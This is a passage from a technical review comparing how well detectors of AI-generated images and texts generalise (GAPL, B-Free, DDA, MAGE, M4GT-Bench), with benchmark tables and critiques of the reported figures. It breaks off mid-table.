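The first stage uses 2,000 images each from ProGAN, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Midjourney, which represent GANs, latent diffusion models and commercial services, and an equal number of photographs. A frozen CLIP encoder turns each image into 1,024 numbers. A small network reduces these to 128, then to one score, and learns to separate AI images from photographs. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which the 128-number features vary most, separately for the AI images and the photographs. The 32 strongest directions from each become GAPL's 64 prototypes. The assumption is that strong directions carry traits common to many AI images, while weak ones carry noise or the quirks of one generator.

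In the second stage, GAPL trains on 550,000 images from a reduced version of Community Forensics that keeps all the generators. The encoder can now change, but only through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix W, giving W + BA. At the team's rank of 16, a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has about 33,000 trainable parameters instead of a million, so the encoder keeps most of what it learned in pretraining.

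An attention step then compares the image's features with each prototype and turns the similarities into weights w_i that add up to 1. Its output is

f̃ = Σ w_i v_i,

where v_i is a learned transformation of prototype i. A linear classifier converts f̃ into the final score.

Since f̃ is a weighted average of the v_i, it always lies in the region between them, so its variance is limited. Qin and colleagues put the limit at D²/4, where D is the largest distance between any two v_i. That is correct for points on a line, but three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle can give D²/3, and the safe general limit is D²/2. Their main point still holds, because the limit does not depend on the number of generators. But limited variance does not by itself guarantee that photographs and AI images stay separable.

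The team tested the parts separately on four benchmarks. The table gives mean accuracy and mAP in per cent.

| Version | Accuracy | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, no prototypes | 60.1 | 66.1 |
| Frozen encoder with prototypes | 71.9 | 82.2 |
| LoRA, no prototypes | 88.5 | 97.9 |
| LoRA with random prototypes | 90.4 | 95.4 |
| Full GAPL | 95.5 | 99.0 |

Tuning the encoder accounts for most of the improvement. Adding prototypes to LoRA raises accuracy by 7 points but mAP by only 1, so they probably help mainly by moving scores to the right side of the threshold. The number of prototypes hardly matters, since 16 already gave 95.3%. Accuracy rose with each of the first three generators used to build the prototypes, then fell with more.

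### Existing detectors on the same varied data

To test whether the varied data alone would have been enough, Qin and colleagues retrained other detectors and some general-purpose image networks on GAPL's exact training images. The table shows mean accuracy on the same four benchmarks: CNNSpot's GAN images, UnivFD's diffusion images, GenImage and Synthbuster. The middle column averages the scores of the released versions, which were trained on other data.

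| Detector or network | Released version | Retrained on GAPL's data |
|---|---|---|
| Co-SPY | 74.5 | 50.4 |
| PatchForensics | – | 55.2 |
| NPR | 77.8 | 55.4 |
| UnivFD | 77.3 | 59.8 |
| D3 | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| CLIP ViT | – | 73.2 |
| ResNet | – | 73.3 |
| Effort | – | 77.5 |
| AIDE | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| ConvNeXt | – | 86.2 |
| Swin-T | – | 89.7 |
| GAPL | – | 95.5 |

UnivFD performed better when trained on ProGAN alone than on thousands of generators, and Co-SPY ended up no better than chance. Swin-T, an image transformer not designed for detection, beat every published detector tested except GAPL. Qin and colleagues conclude that specialised detectors rely on one type of trace, which a varied training set dilutes.

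That explanation fits UnivFD and NPR reasonably well, since UnivFD's encoder is frozen and NPR uses only the relations between neighbouring pixels. It is less convincing for Co-SPY, which scored between 49.4% and 51.9% on all four benchmarks. Such uniform scores suggest that the retrained detector gave nearly every image the same label, and without AP we cannot tell whether a different threshold would have helped. The detectors that Zhang and colleagues trained on Community Forensics still ranked GenImage's images fairly well, so training on varied data does not usually destroy a detector's ability to rank images.

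The AIDE figure is also doubtful. The supplement lists the same four scores for AIDE's released version, but the main paper gives that version different scores, so it is unclear whether the 85.2% comes from a retrained AIDE.

### Six benchmarks

For their main comparison, Qin and colleagues ran released detectors on six benchmarks with 55 test subsets. In 29 of those subsets, none of the generators were in GAPL's training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with mean AP in the last column.

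| Detector | Training images | CNNSpot's GANs | UnivFD's set | GenImage | Synthbuster | Chameleon | Community Forensics | Mean | Mean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | ProGAN | 75.3 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 50.3 | 57.0 | 51.5 | 56.4 | 63.1 |
| UnivFD | ProGAN | 89.4 | 82.2 | 70.0 | 67.6 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 70.1 | 77.2 |
| AIDE | ProGAN | 88.4 | 96.7 | 92.0 | 48.0 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 72.2 | 73.3 |
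| SAFE | ProGAN | 96.2 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 44.7 | 59.2 | 50.0 | 73.6 | 79.2 |
| NPR | ProGAN | 90.8 | 95.1 | 86.2 | 38.9 | 57.4 | 73.8 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| DRCT | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 79.8 | 49.6 | 67.5 | 73.7 |
| Co-SPY | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 65.6 | 76.8 | 78.0 | 77.4 | 68.8 | 67.9 | 72.4 | 82.3 |
| B-Free | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 81.1 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 93.8 |
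| AIDE | 8 generators | 85.3 | 98.5 | 99.7 | 52.7 | 65.8 | 50.1 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| D3 | 9 generators | 93.0 | 94.8 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 61.0 | 73.6 | 83.2 | 88.0 |
| Community Forensics | about 4,800 generators | 92.3 | 94.0 | 84.0 | 87.0 | 77.5 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 93.4 |
| GAPL | about 4,800 generators | 97.2 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 91.1 | 71.0 | 89.4 | 90.4 | 94.9 |

GAPL has the best mean accuracy, 3.5 points above the Community Forensics detector, which trained on about ten times as many images. B-Free comes third, having trained on images from one Stable Diffusion model that were closely paired with photographs. GAPL caught only 60.1% of Synthbuster's DALL·E 3 images, but at least 92% of the images from each of that benchmark's other eight generators.

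GAPL did worst on Chameleon, the only one of the six benchmarks made of images that people posted. It scored 71.0% there, while DRCT, trained on a single generator family, scored 79.8%. The threshold is not the main reason for the gap, since GAPL's AP was also lower, at 75.6% against 85.2%.

One possible cause is that GAPL's prototypes respond to visible flaws, which should be rare in Chameleon because its annotators removed obvious fakes. Qin and colleagues looked at the AI images that gave a particular prototype an unusually high weight and found that they shared visible traits, such as distorted objects and unrealistic lines for one prototype and overly smooth surfaces for another. The training images may also have been too clean. The paper describes random cropping and padding but no compression or blurring, whereas Park and Owens altered their training images heavily.

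Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) later retested GAPL and DRCT in *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* and got different results. DRCT no longer led on Chameleon, where its balanced accuracy was 68.9% against GAPL's 69.3%, possibly because the two groups used different versions of DRCT. GAPL was far ahead on two other sets of images collected online, with 86.0% against 74.2% on WildRF and 86.2% against 74.5% on SynthWildX. GAPL's training therefore carries over to many images posted online, though Chameleon remains difficult for it.

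The retest also removed a bias from GenImage by lightly compressing the AI images, so that the real and AI images were all JPEG files. GAPL still scored 95.6%, but SAFE fell from 95.5% in the table above to 51.1%, and NPR fell from 86.2% to 46.7%. SAFE's and NPR's original scores on GenImage evidently depended on the file format or on traces that light compression removes.

### Newer encoders change the picture

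GAPL needed LoRA because CLIP's frozen features could not separate images made by thousands of generators from photographs. CLIP dates from 2021, and newer encoders do not seem to have this limit.

*Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) trained only a linear layer on several frozen encoders, using GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and no augmentation. On Chameleon, the older encoders MetaCLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 scored 60.6% to 64.4%. Their successors, MetaCLIP 2, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, scored 85.9% to 93.0%, and Perception Encoder, another recent encoder, scored 95.9%. All four recent encoders scored well above GAPL's 71.0%, with training images from one generator instead of about 4,800.

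Zhou and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. Developers train these encoders on web images, and the number of pages from the AI-art sites Civitai and Liblib in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, rose quickly from 2023. If they are right, the encoders have already learned from in-the-wild AI images, without any labels for detection. The paper does not test this with a controlled pretraining experiment. Chameleon's AI images come partly from the same two sites, so some of the test images could have been in an encoder's pretraining data. The newer encoders were also less accurate on images that had been heavily shared or re-photographed from a screen, and they did poorly on images with only a small edited region.

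The classifier on top of the encoder still affects the result. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, also trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone. With a linear layer, their mean accuracy over seven benchmarks was 67.6% for CLIP and 86.4% for a Perception Encoder of the same size class. They then replaced the linear layer with 16 pairs of real and AI prototypes, one pair for each of 16 kinds of image content. With the largest Perception Encoder, this raised the mean from 88.1% to 97.2%, almost entirely because the detector flagged fewer photographs as AI-generated. It scored 96.1% on Chameleon, but that score depended on the number of pairs. With 64 pairs, accuracy on Chameleon dropped to 73.9% while AP stayed above 99%, and 16 pairs worked best on Chameleon itself.

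With a strong encoder, careful selection can also reduce the number of generators needed. In *SSAFE*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared images from 28 generators using Perception Encoder's features, grouped similar generators, and chose eight that covered the groups as widely as possible. A linear layer trained on 10,000 images selected in this way scored 96.4% on the team's own test set, against 94.9% for 10,000 images chosen at random. The test set draws on the same collection of AI images that the team used to compare the generators, so the result is weak evidence about generators outside that collection. On AIGIBench, training on the selected images gave 89.4%, slightly more than the 88.5% from the benchmark's own 288,000 training images, which come from only two generators.

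## Small, carefully paired lab sets: B-Free and DDA

B-Free and DDA are the best argument that a detector does not need in-the-wild training data. Their developers trained them on COCO photographs, each paired with an AI version made with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Neither training set includes AI images that people had posted online, yet both detectors classify images from social media far better than the lab-trained detectors in AIGIBench.

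### Making AI images out of photographs

Park and Owens generated images from photographs' captions, which matches the subjects only loosely. Each generated image has its own composition, and usually a different size and file format from the photograph.

Guillaro and colleagues built the B-Free set from 51,517 COCO photographs. They used the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which redraws whatever part of an image the user marks. If the user marks nothing, the model regenerates the whole picture with the same content. The team also had the model replace an object in each photograph, once with another object of the same category and once with one from a different category. They then made a second version of all three results with the original background pasted back, which gave six AI images per photograph, or 309,102 in total.

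B-Free is a DINOv2 network trained end to end on equal numbers of photographs and AI images, using crops of 504 by 504 pixels and no resizing.

DDA uses only the last stage of the generator. A latent diffusion model includes an autoencoder, with an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that turns the compressed version back into pixels. Running a photograph through both, without any denoising in between, produces a copy that looks identical. An earlier detector, AlignedForensics, was trained on such copies. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found that the copies still differ from the photographs in their finest detail. JPEG compression had probably removed much of that detail from the photographs, and the decoder put some back. The detector SAFE flagged 93% of the copies, but far fewer once the team blanked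 out a small part of the highest frequencies.

DDA therefore adds two steps. It replaces the copy's high-frequency content with the photograph's, then blends the two images:

x_mix = r · x_photo + (1 − r) · x_copy,

where r is a random number between zero and a fixed upper limit. The training set has only 11,800 photographs and one copy of each. By the team's estimate the copies take about 35 minutes to make, against 259 hours for B-Free's images.

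### One photograph and its copy

As an example, a COCO photograph of a dog, saved as a JPEG, includes a short strip of pixels in the dog's fur. A cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, describes the strip as an average brightness plus amounts of variation at finer and finer scales. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern Chen and colleagues describe.

| Version of the strip | Average | Slow variation | Fine variation | Finest variation |
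|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder copy | 202 | 17 | 3 | −2 |
| Copy with the photograph's fine detail | 202 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Blended half and half | 201 | 18.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the AI image were a dog generated from a caption, the detector could use the pose, the background, the image size or the file format to tell it from the photograph. The autoencoder copy shows the same dog at the same size, which removes those clues. But the detector can still separate the first two rows with a simple rule, because only the copy has anything in the last two columns. A detector that learned this rule would flag an uncompressed photograph straight from a camera and miss an AI image that a website had compressed.

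The rule no longer works in the third row. Only the decoder's small error in the broader structure of the image remains, and blending makes it even smaller. An average of 201 in one strip isn't enough to tell whether the strip comes from a photograph, so the detector has to learn how such errors are arranged across many pixels.

DDA's data is hard to learn from. Chen and colleagues could not get a ResNet to converge on it, and a linear classifier on a frozen DINOv2 averaged only 66.0% balanced accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 90.6% when they fine-tuned DINOv2 with LoRA. B-Free leaves more differences for a detector to learn, since its denoising steps also change the lowest frequencies. However, it does not match the high frequencies, and Chen and colleagues object that its file formats still offer a shortcut. B-Free relies on random compression and blurring during training to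 hide such differences.

*Déjà VAE* describes the opposite shortcut. Its copies were smoother than the originals, so a detector could learn that smooth images are AI-generated. To prevent this, the paper added blurred photographs labelled "real" to the training data. Without them, false alarms on degraded GenImage photographs rose from 5.0% to 29.8%. The two findings are compatible if the decoder loses some real detail and adds a faint texture.

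### How much of the gain comes from pairing

Guillaro and colleagues trained the same network on sets of AI images made in different ways, using the same compression and blurring each time. The scores below are percentages, averaged over images from seven generators and from WildRF's three social platforms.

| AI training images | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from captions | 93.5 | 61.9 |
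| Autoencoder copies | 94.6 | 80.7 |
| Regenerated photographs | 94.7 | 81.4 |
| The same, with standard image mixing | 95.3 | 78.6 |
| Regenerated, plus objects replaced within a category | 98.0 | 92.2 |
| The same, plus objects from other categories | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| The same, plus scaling, noise and other alterations | 99.3 | 96.4 |

Switching from captions to copies raised balanced accuracy by 19 points but AUC by only one point. The caption-trained detector already ranked images well, but most of its scores for AI images fell below the threshold. Pairing moved them above it, whereas Yang and colleagues would correct for the low scores by recalibrating on new data.

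Replacing objects added another 14 points of accuracy and 4 of AUC. Standard ways of mixing training images did not have this effect, so the gain did not come from extra variety alone. One possible reason is that the versions with a restored background are labelled AI although most of their pixels come from a photograph, so the detector has to respond to a small amount of evidence. That should help with new generators whose traces are weak.

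The team also trained this network on D³, a set of about 8 million AI images that four generators made from captions. On the same tests, D³ and B-Free's data both gave an AUC of 99.0%, but balanced accuracy was 87.5% with D³ and 95.2% with B-Free's data, which has about one twenty-sixth as many AI images. Careful selection can also make up for a dataset's small size. The 10,000 images that Lee and colleagues chose gave 98.3% accuracy on real photographs, higher than three larger sets did.

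DDA's cleanest test compares training on plain autoencoder copies with training on fully aligned ones, using the same network and settings. Alignment raised balanced accuracy from 86.2% to 95.5% on GenImage, from 62.8% to 74.3% on Chameleon, from 91.6% to 95.2% on WildRF, and from 81.8% to 87.3% on SynthWildX, a set of images from X. The WildRF and SynthWildX figures are averages of the scores listed for each platform or generator. The paper's own averages show larger gains, but most of them don't match the listed scores.

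Pairing also helped networks designed by others. RINE, which has a frozen CLIP encoder, had an AUC of 83.0% after training on a lab set of latent diffusion images and 89.9% after training on B-Free's data. In the experiment by Konstantinidou and colleagues, RINE reached 80.8% after training on a similar lab set and 94.8% after training on the Twitter set. The encoders and test sets differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that posted images may help a detector with a frozen encoder more than paired ones do. B-Free's own network depends heavily on training the encoder, and its AUC dropped from 99.0% to 80.8% when the encoder was frozen and only a linear layer was trained.

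### Results on posted images

B-Free's balanced accuracy was about 93% on WildRF and 95.6% on SynthWildX. Its developers also collected 1,400 viral images, both real and AI-generated, including several reposted versions of the same image, and tracked detectors' accuracy on them for 100 days after the first post. Most other detectors fell below 70% after one day, while B-Free stayed at about 92%.

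DDA's paper reports 95.1% on WildRF, slightly higher than B-Free. But the team decided when to stop training by checking accuracy "on all datasets", so the test sets probably influenced the result.

Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, compared B-Free and DDA with detectors trained on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 part of GenImage. They also trained a plain DINOv2 on B-Free's data. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent at a threshold of 0.5. The last column is the average over the four sets shown plus GenImage, Synthbuster and a newer lab benchmark, AIGI-Quality-Paradox.

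| Detector | Training data | Chameleon | SynthWildX | WildRF | AIGIBench's posted images | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | GenImage, one part | 63.1 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| Effort | GenImage, one part | 60.3 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 59.8 | 68.4 |
| DRCT | GenImage, one part | 63.9 | 70.7 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| Plain DINOv2 | B-Free's pairs | 77.0 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 81.7 | 87.4 |
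| B-Free | B-Free's pairs | 76.0 | 95.7 | 93.3 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| DDA | DDA's pairs | 82.4 | 90.9 | 90.3 | 81.6 | 88.1 |

B-Free and DDA, each trained on a single generator, scored much higher than AIGIBench's eleven detectors on two benchmarks. On SocialRF, B-Free scored 85.2% and DDA 76.4%, while none of the eleven got above 59.1%. On CommunityAI, B-Free scored 81.7% and DDA 86.7%, while the best of the eleven reached 67%.

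The network explains some of this, but probably not most of it. CLIP averaged 87.5% over five of the benchmarks when Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it on B-Free's data. Effort, which also builds on CLIP but was trained on GenImage, averaged 66.1% on the same five.

The ranking of the two paired detectors is much less certain. B-Free's WildRF scores in this comparison are the same as those in its own paper, so they may not come from a new test. Compared with its own paper, DDA scored 8 points higher on Chameleon and 5 points lower on WildRF.

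### Images that paired training still misses

Of the six generators in AIGI-Quality-Paradox, FLUX was the hardest for both detectors. B-Free scored 65.3% on FLUX images and DDA 78.1%, but both scored at least 88% on each of the other five generators. The plain DINOv2 scored 49.3%, which is about chance. B-Free scored 92.3% on the 1,000 FLUX images in its developers' own test, so the model version or the settings probably matter too.

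Part of the trouble may be that FLUX has its own autoencoder. *Déjà VAE* tested how specific an autoencoder's traces are by passing images through it and measuring how far their features moved. The features hardly move if the image came from the same decoder. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of photographs, the test caught 94% to 100% of images from four Stable Diffusion versions when it used the exact decoder, but 7% to 42% when it used a nearly identical one. With two releases of the SDXL autoencoder, whose weights differ only slightly, it caught 7% and 100% of the same images.

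Trained detectors learn something broader than this, but it isn't universal. DDA, trained on copies made with the Stable Diffusion 2.1 autoencoder, detected 98.3% of similar copies made with SDXL's autoencoder and 73.9% of those made with Stable Diffusion 3.5's. Adding copies from other autoencoders to its training set did not raise its average. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the AlignedForensics training with other autoencoders and also found that the detectors struggled with generators whose autoencoder differed from the one used in training. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) argues that such training makes detectors focus on traces of reconstruction, and adds copies restored by a GAN to the training data.

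Posting an image online removes some of these traces. The detector in *Déjà VAE* was trained on 5,000 photographs and their copies, and detected 87.5% of GenImage's AI images at the same 5% false-positive rate, slightly more than SimLBR, which was trained on 162,000 generated images. On Chameleon, it detected 33.9% and SimLBR detected 84.0%. A mild blur, or one resize followed by JPEG compression, lowered its recall by 19 to 27 points. B-Free and DDA are more robust, but DDA's developers say its main weakness is heavily processed images. They also found that DDA classifies some smartphone photographs as AI-generated, probably because the phone's camera software uses AI to enhance them.

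Cao and colleagues looked for missed images more directly, by training a generator to produce them. They added LoRA modules to Stable Diffusion and adjusted them to minimise

−log(1 − p) + λd,

where p is the detector's probability that the image is AI-generated and d measures how much the picture has changed from what the unmodified generator would have produced. The first term rewards images that the detector takes for photographs, and the second keeps them realistic. The team then trained the detector further on 20,000 of these images.

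For the plain DINOv2 trained on B-Free's pairs, new images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 raised the mean over seven benchmarks from 87.4% to 93.9%, and the Chameleon score from 77.0% to 86.6%. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had also made the pairs, so the paired set had left out much of what its own generator can produce. FLUX remained difficult, at 66.8%.

The hard images seem to be similar for different detectors. The team used ResNet-50, UnivFD and DRCT in turn to guide the generator, and the resulting images largely overlapped in ResNet-50's feature space. Training ResNet-50 on images guided by all three detectors gave 76.7%, against 76.0% for the same number of images guided by ResNet-50 alone. The images also overlapped with those from DALL·E 3, Midjourney and FLUX. The test did not include B-Free or DDA, so the images that are hard for them may differ.

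BigGAN's images formed a separate cluster, and the extra training did not help ResNet-50 with them. B-Free scored 68.8% on GenImage's BigGAN images but 91.9% on BigGAN images from another benchmark. The GenImage ones are only 128 pixels wide and B-Free has to pad them to 504, so their small size may be more of a problem than the type of generator.

### Why matching mattered little in Community Forensics

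Park and Owens matched images by caption and found only a marginal effect, which is consistent with the B-Free results. In B-Free's experiments, the caption-matched set was the worst of all, and the large gain came from copying the photograph itself, which Park and Owens did not try. Their result and the first row of B-Free's table both suggest that a shared caption is not enough.

The variety of Community Forensics also reduces the need for pairing, because one generator's traits, such as a fixed image size, cannot separate real images from AI ones across thousands of generators. Dataset size alone seems less effective. D³ has about three times as many AI images as Community Forensics but only four generators, and the detector trained on it made more mistakes at the threshold than B-Free's.

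## Text: training on many language models and kinds of writing

Posting damages the traces that image detectors rely on, for example through JPEG compression, but it usually leaves text intact. Detecting AI-generated text is difficult because the detector has only the words to go on, mainly which ones the writer chose and how predictable they are. Both depend on the kind of writing as well as on the writer, so a varied training set needs many kinds of human writing as well as many language models.

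Researchers often measure predictability as perplexity, using a language model that gives each of the n words in a text a probability p in its context:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, the perplexity is 2.2. If a writer replaces the two words with probability 0.4 with less expected ones, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.1, it rises to 6.7. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their texts usually have lower perplexity than human ones. But people also write predictable text, such as short news summaries, and a detector that relies on perplexity will flag it as AI-generated.

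Texts can also be very short. In *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) trained and tested a detector on scientific abstracts cut to different lengths. It was 99.0% accurate on full abstracts and 94.5% accurate on the first 125 characters, about twenty words.

Text also contains accidental clues, like the file formats in GenImage. For *M4GT-Bench* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024), the same group removed runs of blank lines and stray commas that web scraping and PDF conversion had left in the human texts. A detector could have used these to recognise human writing.

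### MAGE: from one known model to unfamiliar writing

*MAGE* (2023) generated all its machine texts itself, although its full title refers to detection "in the wild". Its human texts come from ten existing datasets covering seven writing tasks, including Reddit arguments, Yelp reviews, news, short stories and scientific abstracts. MAGE is closer to Community Forensics than to TWIGMA, since it samples many generators instead of collecting AI-generated content that people posted.

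The machine texts come from 27 language models in seven families, such as OpenAI's GPT models, LLaMA and OPT. Every model continued human texts from their first 30 words. The OpenAI models also wrote from a topic alone, or from a topic with a description of the source. The corpus has 447,674 texts, including 319,071 for training, according to *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026).

MAGE has eight test settings. The table shows the results for the best detector, Longformer, a pretrained transformer that can read long texts. All figures are percentages, and "accepted" again means not flagged.

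| Setting | Machine texts caught | Human texts accepted | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One source of writing, one known model | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 99 |
| 2. All ten sources, one model family | 96.9 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 99 |
| 3. One source, all model families | 97.2 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 99 |
| 4. All sources, all families | 98.3 | 82.8 | 90.5 | 99 |
| 5. A model family absent from training | 89.9 | 83.3 | 86.6 | 95 |
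| 6. A source absent from training | 98.8 | 38.1 | 68.4 | 93 |
| 7. Four new sources and a new model, GPT-4 | 99.1 | 52.5 | 75.8 | 94 |
| 8. Setting 7 with paraphrased texts | 81.7 | 52.2 | 66.9 | 75 |

The first four settings test the detector on the same mixture it trained on, as Qin and colleagues did with images. Balanced accuracy again falls as the mixture widens, from 96.6% to 90.5%. The MAGE team also measured how much human and machine texts differed in grammar and in the names, dates and numbers they mention. The differences were clear for one model and one source, where dates alone could reveal whether a person or a machine wrote a text, but they nearly vanished once the team pooled all the models and sources.

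Longformer lost a few points on text from unfamiliar models. It did far worse on unfamiliar kinds of writing, classifying 62% of the human texts from a new source as machine-generated. The most false alarms came from a collection of very short stories and two collections of news, which have low average perplexity. Image detectors trained in the lab usually make the opposite error, classifying almost everything as a photograph.

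The training set probably adds to the false alarms, because each human text can have dozens of machine counterparts, which pushes a network towards the "machine" label. This would also explain why Longformer recognised fewer human texts as human when the team added more language models.

In setting 8, GPT-3.5 rewrote both the human texts and the GPT-4 texts sentence by sentence, and the team labelled every rewritten text as machine-generated. It is debatable whether a person's argument in a chatbot's wording counts as AI text, so this setting measures something slightly different from the other seven.

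### What moving the threshold recovered

An AUC of 93% with a balanced accuracy of 68.4% suggests a badly placed threshold. MAGE adjusted it using a labelled sample of 0.1% of the data from each source, which was four texts for the Reddit arguments. It calculated a threshold for each of the ten detectors in setting 6 and applied the average threshold everywhere.

| Setting | Machine texts caught | Human texts accepted | Balanced accuracy |
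|---|---|---|---|
| 5. New model family | 89.9 → 89.2 | 83.3 → 86.1 | 86.6 → 87.6 |
| 6. New source | 98.8 → 80.5 | 38.1 → 82.9 | 68.4 → 81.8 |
| 7. New sources and GPT-4 | 99.1 → 84.1 | 52.5 → 88.8 | 75.8 → 86.5 |
| 8. The same, paraphrased | 81.7 → 37.1 | 52.2 → 88.8 | 66.9 → 62.9 |

The formula from Yang and colleagues needs a second term to cover this case. If the human texts are the unfamiliar part, the correction to the log odds is

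Δ(x) = −log [P_test(x | human) / P_train(x | human)].

Typical texts from the new source were rare among the human training examples, so Δ is negative and the right threshold is higher than the one the detector learned. For unfamiliar AI images, the right threshold was lower. When a feed contains both new models and new kinds of writing, one change requires a lower threshold and the other a higher one, so no single shift can correct for both.

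Setting 7 is the best evidence that the new threshold works on other sources, since its four (news, dialogues, medical answers and film reviews) were not among the ten used to compute the average. But the new threshold is stricter, and it missed most paraphrased texts because they score closer to human ones.

Guillaro and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect such a sample. It is small here, but someone still has to know which of its texts are human. Some later studies do not deal with this problem. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), for example, uses the labels of the test texts to pick the best threshold for each test.

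### The same settings with newer models

In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) reran MAGE's settings with texts from three newer models added to the training data. For setting 7 they also added texts from OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. They kept only the machine texts that continue a human opening, and retrained Longformer on them. Its balanced accuracy was 90.9% in setting 4 and 71.7% in setting 7, the latter slightly worse than the 75.8% reported in 2023.

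The paper compared Longformer with a simple linear classifier that uses 284 countable features of a text, such as its parts of speech, emotional vocabulary and named entities. The linear classifier did worse than Longformer in setting 4 (83.8%) but better in setting 7 (81.2%). The AUCs in setting 7 were nearly equal (89.2% for Longformer and 88.3% for the linear classifier), so the linear classifier's advantage there again came from the threshold.

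Most of the 284 features hurt performance on new material. Using only three measures of lexical richness (how varied a text's vocabulary is) raised the simple classifier's F1 score in setting 7 from 81.1% to 89.4%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is averaged here over the two classes. El Attar and colleagues used the same test set to choose the order for dropping features, so the exact gain is optimistic. Still, removing these three measures hurt performance on every unseen model family and source, which was not true of the other feature groups.

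Their results for OpenAI's models also suggest that variety helps. A classifier trained only on OpenAI texts scored an F1 of 55.5% on other OpenAI texts, while one trained on texts from the six other model families scored 61.0%. The second classifier also had more training data, which may have helped.

### Leaving out one generator at a time

M4 tests transfer between models more directly, by training a detector on one generator and testing it on another. It has about 148,000 texts in seven languages, and the English ones cover Wikipedia, Reddit, how-to guides, abstracts and peer reviews. Detectors trained on ChatGPT did well on Cohere, a commercial model, and vice versa. Transfer failed both to and from BLOOMz, an open multilingual model. Most detectors trained on other generators missed more than half of the BLOOMz texts, and the commercial detector GPTZero caught between 0% and 7.6% of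 them.

Wang and colleagues say that this happened to every detector they trained, but they also report that RoBERTa, a widely used pretrained language model, averaged 99.4% accuracy on Wikipedia articles. The average could not be that high if accuracy had collapsed on one of four generators, unless it excludes the cross-generator tests.

M4GT-Bench adds student essays and texts from GPT-4. It trains each detector on all the generators except one, then tests it on that one. Each of these test sets has equal numbers of human and machine texts, so the false-positive rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall. The table gives the false-positive rates and recall, in per cent, for RoBERTa, its multilingual version XLM-R, and GLTR, a simple classifier that uses only how highly a language model ranks each word.

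| Generator left out | RoBERTa: caught / false alarms | XLM-R: caught / false alarms | GLTR: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 100 / 1 | 99 / 7 | 89 / 22 |
| ChatGPT | 100 / 34 | 100 / 29 | 96 / 21 |
| GPT-4 | 100 / 41 | 100 / 44 | 98 / 20 |
| Cohere | 99 / 42 | 98 / 26 | 99 / 20 |
| davinci-003 | 99 / 40 | 90 / 22 | 78 / 18 |
| Dolly-v2 | 97 / 42 | 85 / 26 | 72 / 17 |
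| BLOOMz | 60 / 40 | 72 / 26 | 50 / 16 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors generalise poorly to unseen generators. But in their table, when each of six generators was left out of training in turn, RoBERTa still caught at least 97% of the texts from five of them. Its accuracy fell to about 80% because it flagged roughly 40% of the human texts. Leaving out one generator is unlikely to have caused these false alarms by itself. The human test texts probably differ from those used in training, since the benchmark combines an original set with a much larger one that the team added and cleaned later. GLTR, which does not use formatting or topic, produced no more false alarms than on the random split.

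The detectors did fail to generalise to BLOOMz, and all three missed many of its texts. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is its fine-tuning, which was mainly on standard language-processing tasks. People who studied a few samples noticed that BLOOMz texts sometimes ended in strings of numbers or repeated YES and NO. In a separate test, detectors trained on all the generators had to name which one wrote each text, and BLOOMz was the easiest to identify. Its texts are so unlike those of the other models that detectors recognise them easily after training on them but often miss them otherwise.

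Results on MAGE support this explanation. A detector trained on other model families classified texts from BLOOM-7B with 96.4% accuracy. BLOOM-7B is a smaller version of the model from which BLOOMz was made, and it has not had that fine-tuning. The hardest family to classify in MAGE is FLAN-T5, which was also fine-tuned on large collections of language tasks.

### Twelve thousand texts from two to five model families

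Unlike the experiments above, *Breaking the Generator Barrier* (Pu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the variety of a training set from its size. It kept the training set at 12,000 MAGE texts, divided evenly among two, three, four or five model families, and tested the detectors on OPT and FLAN-T5, two families left out of training.

They compared existing detectors with one of their own, which splits the output of BERT, an older pretrained language network, into two parts. One part is meant to hold evidence of machine writing, and the other the marks of a particular generator. During training, a penalty keeps each part small, and features of one part are mixed into the other so that the detector learns to tolerate them. A final stage removes from each part whatever helps with the other's task. Like FiSeR for images, this method requires labels showing which model wrote each text.

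The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Detector | Test family | 2 families | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
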